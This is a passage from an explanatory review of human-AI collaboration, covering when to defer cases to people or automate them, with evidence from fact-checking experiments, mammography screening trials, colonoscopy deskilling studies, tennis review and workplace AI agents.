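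Let x be the AI's probability and A(x) the share of cases that people get right after seeing x. The AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If people's accuracy depends only on x, and not on the wording or on which other cases the system decides, A(x) is all the designer needs to know about them, because it already includes the effects of their biases, private knowledge and any loss of effort.

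The system should decide a case itself whenever max(x, 1 − x) is greater than A(x). For the remaining cases, the shape of the curve A(x) determines how much to tell people. Suppose the system could report 40% and 60% separately, or report both as 50%. If the curve is convex (bends upwards), the average of A(0.4) and A(0.6) is at least A(0.5), so precise reports are at least as good. If confident predictions made people stop trying, the curve could bend downwards, and vaguer reports would then be better.

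### Testing the division on fact-checkers

To measure the curve, the researchers had 1,501 online participants each judge 30 statements based on Wikipedia, with probabilities from GPT-4o. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The curve was roughly convex, and these are three points on it:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | People who see it are right | AI alone is right |
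|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People improved on the AI's decisions only when its confidence was low. The best policy therefore let the AI decide statements to which it assigned a probability below 33% or above 69%, and let people decide the rest after seeing that probability.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, fixed a list of policies before testing them on 2,000 new participants. The times below are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided, which took people no time.

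| Policy | Accuracy | Person's time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide after seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 |
| Divided, people see the AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Divided, people don't see it | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Dividing the statements was more accurate than advising people on all of them and took less than half the time. Once the system had divided the statements, showing people the AI's probability made no clear difference. Advice with only three levels worked as well as exact probabilities.

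Whether dividing the statements between people and the AI is better than full automation depends on how much a correct answer is worth. Dividing them without giving advice took 16 seconds of a person's time per statement and raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, or about 19 minutes for each extra correct answer. Advising people on every statement took 45 seconds per statement and gave worse results than the AI alone.

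The predictions from the first experiment were all within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted. This is probably because statements that are easy for the AI also tend to be easy for people. That correlation violates the assumption that only x matters, but not by enough to change the recommended policy.

Like the radiologists, the fact-checkers gave the AI too little influence, but mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Statements they called definitely false were true 29% of the time. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting how much weight they gave the AI would add only 0.1. Telling people how good the AI is may therefore help radiologists more than amateur fact-checkers.

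Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when the AI rated it 50:50, but this did little harm to accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues used the same curve to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, the model alone was right 86.4% of the time. People who received its advice on every statement would be right 83.0% of the time, and the best division of statements between people and the AI would give 86.7% accuracy. Under that division, people would decide 14% of the statements, mostly ones on which they were only slightly more accurate than the AI. The prediction assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

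### The average over many experiments

These two experiments fit a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

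The results varied widely, and two differences between the experiments explain part of this:

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

Only 34 results came from creative tasks, and the true average effect for those tasks could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need a person's ideas with routine parts that AI can do, so it divides naturally between them.

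In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence about advice but provides little evidence about dividing cases. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, with a wide margin of error, from −0.42 to +0.87.

The experiments predate most research on generative AI, but newer evidence is no more favourable. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor from the same group, reports that people and algorithms together performed on average 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, based on 171 results. Neither average accounts for people's time, so advice that halved the work without changing accuracy would count as no gain.

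### Automating, advising or leaving the AI out

*Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) provides a framework that helps explain why it matters whether the person or the AI is stronger. According to Qi and Wang's summary, an organisation can automate a task, have AI assist a person, or not use AI, and the best choice depends on how the person and the AI complement each other.

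Let r be the share of correct advice that people adopt when they would otherwise have been wrong, and w the share of wrong advice they adopt when they would otherwise have been right. Fügener and colleagues prove that automating is more accurate than advising when

[p_a/(1 − p_a)] / [p_h/(1 − p_h)] > (1 − w)/(1 − r).

The left side is the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. The right side is the rate at which people ignore wrong advice divided by the rate at which they ignore correct advice. By the same reasoning, letting the person decide alone is more accurate than giving them the AI's advice when the left side is below w/r.

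Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment whose measured accuracies can be put into the formula. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were 55% accurate on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI's advice, they reached 69% on the reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, which was better than either alone.

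Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The formula can produce the same pattern without any such difference. Suppose people adopt 30% of correct advice and 10% of wrong advice on both tasks, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They would then classify about 63% of the reviews correctly, well below the AI's 73%, and 83% of the birds, better than either people or the AI alone. People who usually keep their own answer lose most of the benefit of a stronger AI, but a weaker one can still correct a few of their mistakes.

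Advice would beat automation on the hotel reviews only if people were at least 2.2 times as likely to ignore wrong advice as correct advice. That is difficult unless they can recognise a right answer, as the quiz players often could.

### Whether feedback makes advice work

People might learn to use advice better if they found out when it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) and found that only 10 told participants the correct answers. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice.

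When participants received explanations of the AI's answers but no feedback, people working with AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better. When participants received both explanations and feedback, the combination did 0.30 standard deviations better, though the true average could be zero. None of the experiments varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

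In the fact-checking experiment, participants saw the correct answer after every statement and still did worse with advice than the AI did alone. But they got no explanations, and they may have learned little from 30 or 40 statements on unrelated subjects. A radiologist who uses the same software for a year and finds out what happened to the patients has a better chance to learn.

### Losing the second pair of eyes

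When cases are divided between a person and an AI, neither can catch the other's mistakes. For the fact-checkers, a second look at each statement would have added almost nothing to accuracy. A formula that made the best use of both the person's and the AI's probabilities on every statement was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the recommended division.

On the X-rays, an ideal combination of the radiologist's and the AI's judgements would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, while the AI alone was more accurate than 78%. Using both judgements could therefore have improved accuracy, but the radiologists lost this benefit when they did the combining themselves. A hospital could instead record the radiologist's opinion before showing the AI's and let a formula combine them. This would take a radiologist's time on every case, and people who know that a formula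 will adjust their answers may start to exaggerate.

The case for giving advice is stronger when people have information that the system lacks. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that a deferral rule cannot reliably find the cases where the person is better in this situation. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, and more likely to be cancer if not. An AI given only the image can't identify which patients to defer to a doctor. Having such information doesn't guarantee that advice will work, though, since the AI's probabilities did not help radiologists detectably more when they also had the clinical history.

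Where law or policy requires a person to make every decision, advice may be the best option left. Advice raised the fact-checkers' accuracy by over 3 points compared with working alone and saved them a little time.

These experiments measure average accuracy, so they can't show how much a second reader would help when a fault affects many cases at once, as might happen after a hospital replaces its X-ray machines. Checking a random sample of the automated cases could reveal such a fault with much less work than checking them all, but it would not protect patients outside the sample until the fault was found.

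## Evidence from systems in use

Sweden has tested a compromise between having two radiologists read every mammogram and leaving some mammograms to AI alone. In MASAI, a randomised trial within the national screening programme, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas. Women in the comparison group had the usual two readers. Radiologists still made every decision, and the AI determined only which examinations got a second reading.

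*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round. Sensitivity in the table is the share of all these cancers that screening found.

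| | AI-supported reading | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 1.15 readings per woman instead of 2.07, a 44% reduction, with no sign of lost accuracy. The basic rule is easy to apply here, because a system that saves effort without losing accuracy is worth using however valuable a correct decision is.

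The evidence on interval cancers is less precise. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could be from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result only just met the trial's standard, which was to rule out a rise of more than 20%.

The extra cancers are also hard to interpret. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, those that appear before the next round (about 82 with AI and 93 without it). Some of the remaining 65 may be due to chance, and others would probably have been found later. Some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment.

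In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial's results also don't separate the effect of dividing the readings from the effect of the advice. Since the AI group had far fewer second readings, the extra detections probably came from the highlighted areas and the scores. In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, an AI's probabilities did not make radiologists more accurate on average. Showing people where to look may help more than giving them a number to combine with their own estimate.

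MASAI does not support leaving the lower-scoring examinations unread. In a retrospective comparison, the AI version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. With the older version, about one in eight of these cancers would have gone to a single reader. Leaving some examinations unread by any radiologist would require a much stricter threshold.

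### Deferral tested on past cases

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated such a programme with past mammograms from Germany. Their AI cleared examinations it classified as normal with high confidence, flagged those it classified as suspicious with high confidence, and deferred the rest to one radiologist. The table gives results from two screening sites whose images the researchers had not used in training. Specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

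| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations the AI correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Deferral, set to clear more | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Deferral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Deferral, set to find more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI was less accurate than a radiologist overall but more accurate on the examinations it was confident about, so dividing the examinations between them worked better than using either alone. The choice of setting depends on how much it matters to find another cancer compared with avoiding false alarms and limiting radiologists' workload. If six women in 1,000 have cancer, moving from the main setting to the one in the last row finds one more cancer for about every 156 extra false alarms. It also gives radiologists more examinations to read.

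The results depend on two favourable conditions. The data included only cancers that screening had found, so the study could not test how the AI would handle cancers that both radiologists missed. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI decision, but they envisaged the AI filling in a normal report for a radiologist to confirm. If the radiologist checks the image carefully, the AI saves much less effort. Vara, which sells such software, funded the study.

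*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoDoC, a deferral system that works with an existing AI the hospital cannot retrain. CoDoC uses the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis from each past case to estimate, at each score, whether the AI or the clinicians are more likely to be right. It smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores because the disease is rare. Without smoothing, many different thresholds would fit the training cases equally well but perform differently on new ones.

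The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two radiologists read each examination and a third may settle disagreements. The usual process had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. CoDoC reached 68.3% and 96.9% with about two thirds fewer readings. These sensitivities are much lower than the German ones mainly because the two studies defined the correct answer differently. The UK data included every cancer that appeared within 39 months, even those that screening had missed.

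A deferral rule like CoDoC's works only if the AI's confidence score indicates where the clinician would do better. With chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives for three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues found that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have achieved a significant improvement.

As in Raghu and colleagues' study, no clinician in either simulation worked through only the deferred cases. The AI can also be less accurate in use than a hospital expects. Sánchez cites an independent test of a sepsis warning system that hospitals were already using. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the system gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis only 63% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%.

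### Colonoscopy after AI arrives

If relying on AI makes people less accurate when they work without it, any deferral rule that treats their accuracy as fixed will eventually be wrong. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a decline among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, and then used it on some days but not others.

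The study is a before-and-after comparison. Its main measure is the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

| | Examinations | Share with an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points in unaided detection is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the last row gives reason to doubt that lost skill explains all of it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. A similar benefit should have raised these doctors' detection rate from 28.4% to about 35% when they used AI, but their rate with AI was slightly lower than it had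 been before AI was introduced. They may have lost skills that they also needed when using AI, but a change in the patients or the working conditions would explain both the lower unaided rate and the lower rate with AI.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload may have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

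Lost skill and reduced effort call for different remedies. A doctor who has lost the ability to recognise adenomas needs practice, while one who looks less carefully may need only a reason to take more time. Knowing how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel would have helped to tell the two apart, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports on another study, which followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after it was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients and procedures, the rates before and after AI use did not clearly differ. This is evidence against a large loss of skill among inexperienced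 doctors, but the doctors in Budzyń's study were all experienced.

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply move their attention to other parts of the examination. They recommend that doctors regularly practise without AI and that their performance with and without it be recorded separately. In reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors say their study offers hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions. Every doctor in both studies used AI, so neither study has a comparison group of doctors who never did. A hospital group could provide one by introducing AI at randomly chosen centres first and testing the doctors at all its centres without it.

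Attention can also run out within a day. In Montreal, doctors using AI found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three colonoscopies of the day but only 39.9% of later ones, according to *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. This fits the idea that checking alerts takes effort, but the evidence is observational, and later patients may have differed from earlier ones. If the pattern is real, using the AI only for the first few examinations would keep most of its benefit with fewer alerts.

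### Prescribing antibiotics

When a doctor prescribes an antibiotic, the patient may benefit, but growing resistance to the drug harms everyone. The doctor and society can therefore put different values on the same decision, like the employee and employer in the earlier examples.

Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, used administrative data to separate doctors' ability to diagnose bacterial infections from the weight they give to antibiotic resistance. They found that doctors vary widely in both. The two are easy to confuse because doctors who are equally good at diagnosis can still prescribe differently. If one doctor prescribes whenever the chance of a bacterial infection is above 30% and another only when it is above 50%, only the first will prescribe for a patient with a 40% chance.

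Better predictions alone may not change what the first doctor does, because this doctor still prescribes when told that the chance is 40%. A policy that changes who makes some of the decisions can do more. In Ribers and Ullrich's simulations, combining machine predictions with doctors' diagnostic skill reduced prescribing by 25.4% and did more good than the other policies they considered, over a range of assumptions about the harm from resistance.

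This simulation is based on past behaviour, so it supports dividing the decisions only if doctors would diagnose as carefully under the new policy. A doctor who expects an algorithm to settle most cases might examine patients less thoroughly, and the algorithm would then lose the information that made the combination valuable.

### Tennis umpires under review

In professional tennis, the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye can overrule an umpire's call that a ball was in or out. It also provides a quick and precise record of whether each call was right, which most workplaces lack.

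In *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared tennis umpires' calls before and after top tournaments introduced Hawk-Eye review. Umpires' overall mistake rate fell by 8%, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. Umpires also called more balls in, so they wrongly called fewer balls out but missed more that were out. On close serves, they made more mistakes than before, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024).

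*AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains the lower mistake rate using rational inattention and umpires' dislike of being overruled. A public correction makes a mistake worse for the umpire, who therefore has more reason to pay attention. If being overruled is worse after an "out" call than after an "in" call, the umpire will also lean towards "in".

The entropy model from earlier makes this exact. Let L_out be the loss from wrongly calling a ball out, and L_in the loss from wrongly calling it in. The umpire pays attention until the probability that the ball was in reaches one of two levels:

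g_out = (1 − B)/(A − B), where the umpire calls "out", or

g_in = A × g_out, where the umpire calls "in".

Here A = e^(L_out/λ) and B = e^(−L_in/λ). Suppose that close balls are equally likely to be in or out, that either mistake carries a loss of 1 without review, and that the embarrassment of being overruled raises L_out to 1.4 with review. The next table shows the results when attention takes fairly little effort (λ = 0.5) and when it takes a lot (λ = 2), as it might for a very fast ball.

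| | Cheap attention, no review | Cheap attention, review | Expensive attention, no review | Expensive attention, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good balls called out | 6.0% | 2.4% | 18.9% | 6.2% |
| Out balls called in | 6.0% | 7.0% | 18.9% | 34.0% |
| All mistakes | 11.9% | 9.4% | 37.8% | 40.2% |

When attention takes little effort, the umpire looks more carefully and makes fewer mistakes in total. When it takes a lot of effort, trying to look harder achieves little, so the umpire mainly avoids the more embarrassing mistake by calling "in" more often, and makes more mistakes in total. The same dislike of being overruled can lead umpires to make fewer mistakes overall but more on close serves. These numbers are only an illustration, and many other combinations of values would produce the same pattern.

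General improvement over time could explain why umpires made fewer mistakes, but not why they shifted towards "in". They may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, but an umpire who cared only about a fair result might also call more balls in once reviews were available. A review can still award the point correctly after a wrong "in" call, because play goes on, but it cannot restore a rally that a wrong "out" call stopped. To separate the two explanations, a tournament could correct some calls without revealing publicly that the umpire had been wrong.

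### AI teammates and agents at work

People who hand work to a colleague may worry about being unfair or owing a favour. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested whether people delegate more when their partner is an AI. They randomly assigned 2,234 online participants to work with a person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could send messages, edit text and choose or generate images in a shared workspace. The researchers then ran the ads on the social network X, where they appeared about 5 million times.

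People delegated 17% more work to AI partners than to human ones and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. Each worker with an AI partner produced 50% more ads, with better text but worse images. On X, ads from human-AI teams and all-human teams performed about equally well overall.

Delegating still required communication. People with AI partners sent 56% more messages, and a larger share of these contained suggestions, instructions and plans. Like Kirlik's helicopter pilots, they had to spend effort operating the aid, but here the effort seems to have been worthwhile, judging by their output.

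People who delegated more to the AI had ads with better text, but not better images, and their ads were more alike. Ju and Aral randomly assigned people's partners but not how much they delegated, so this pattern does not prove that delegating more improved the text. People who gave clearer instructions may have delegated more and also got better results. The agents generated images with Dall-E 3, so newer agents may not have the same weakness in images.

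Coding agents take the same change further, since one person can direct several at once. Wang and colleagues, whose model of shared attention addresses this situation, cite usage data from OpenAI's coding agent Codex showing that users run several agents at the same time, follow each in a separate thread, and step in to clarify, review or correct. They also cite an internal Anthropic study in which employees faced competing requests from their agents and built tools to sort them. Both observations support the model's assumption that the person's attention is the scarce resource.

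When staff are short, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can change the thresholds at which its customer-service agents pass a case to a person, according to Wang and colleagues. This adjustment follows from the basic rule for deferring. In the earlier example, if a staff shortage raised the cost of asking from 10 to 15 percentage points, the agent should defer only when its confidence is below 70%, rather than 75%.

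However, usage data cannot show whether people delegate the right amount. A programmer who used to approve each of an agent's 50 actions, spending four seconds on each, might now let it act freely and check its progress for a total of 90 seconds. A log would show approvals falling from 50 to none, even though the programmer is still checking and may catch just as many errors. Another programmer with an identical log may have stopped checking altogether. More frequent interruptions are also ambiguous, because the programmer could be supervising more closely or the agent could be less reliable.

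Experience also makes the comparison harder. Experienced users may give agents more freedom because they have learned which tasks are safe, because they choose different tasks, or because they are tired of approving actions. Users who had bad results may also have stopped using agents, leaving the satisfied ones in the data.

In a 2026 McKinsey survey that Wang and colleagues cite, 40% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. This is evidence of wider adoption, but it doesn't show how many decisions people hand over or how well they check them. Workers' own estimates of the effort they save would not be a reliable substitute for measuring it, given how much people in the chatbot experiment overestimated the time they would save.

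A company could learn more by requiring approval in a random sample of sessions and comparing those sessions with the rest on errors in the finished work and time people spend. Letting the agents act freely would be a sensible way to save effort if approval prevented few errors, but if it prevented many, the company would still need to weigh the harm from those errors against the value of the time saved.
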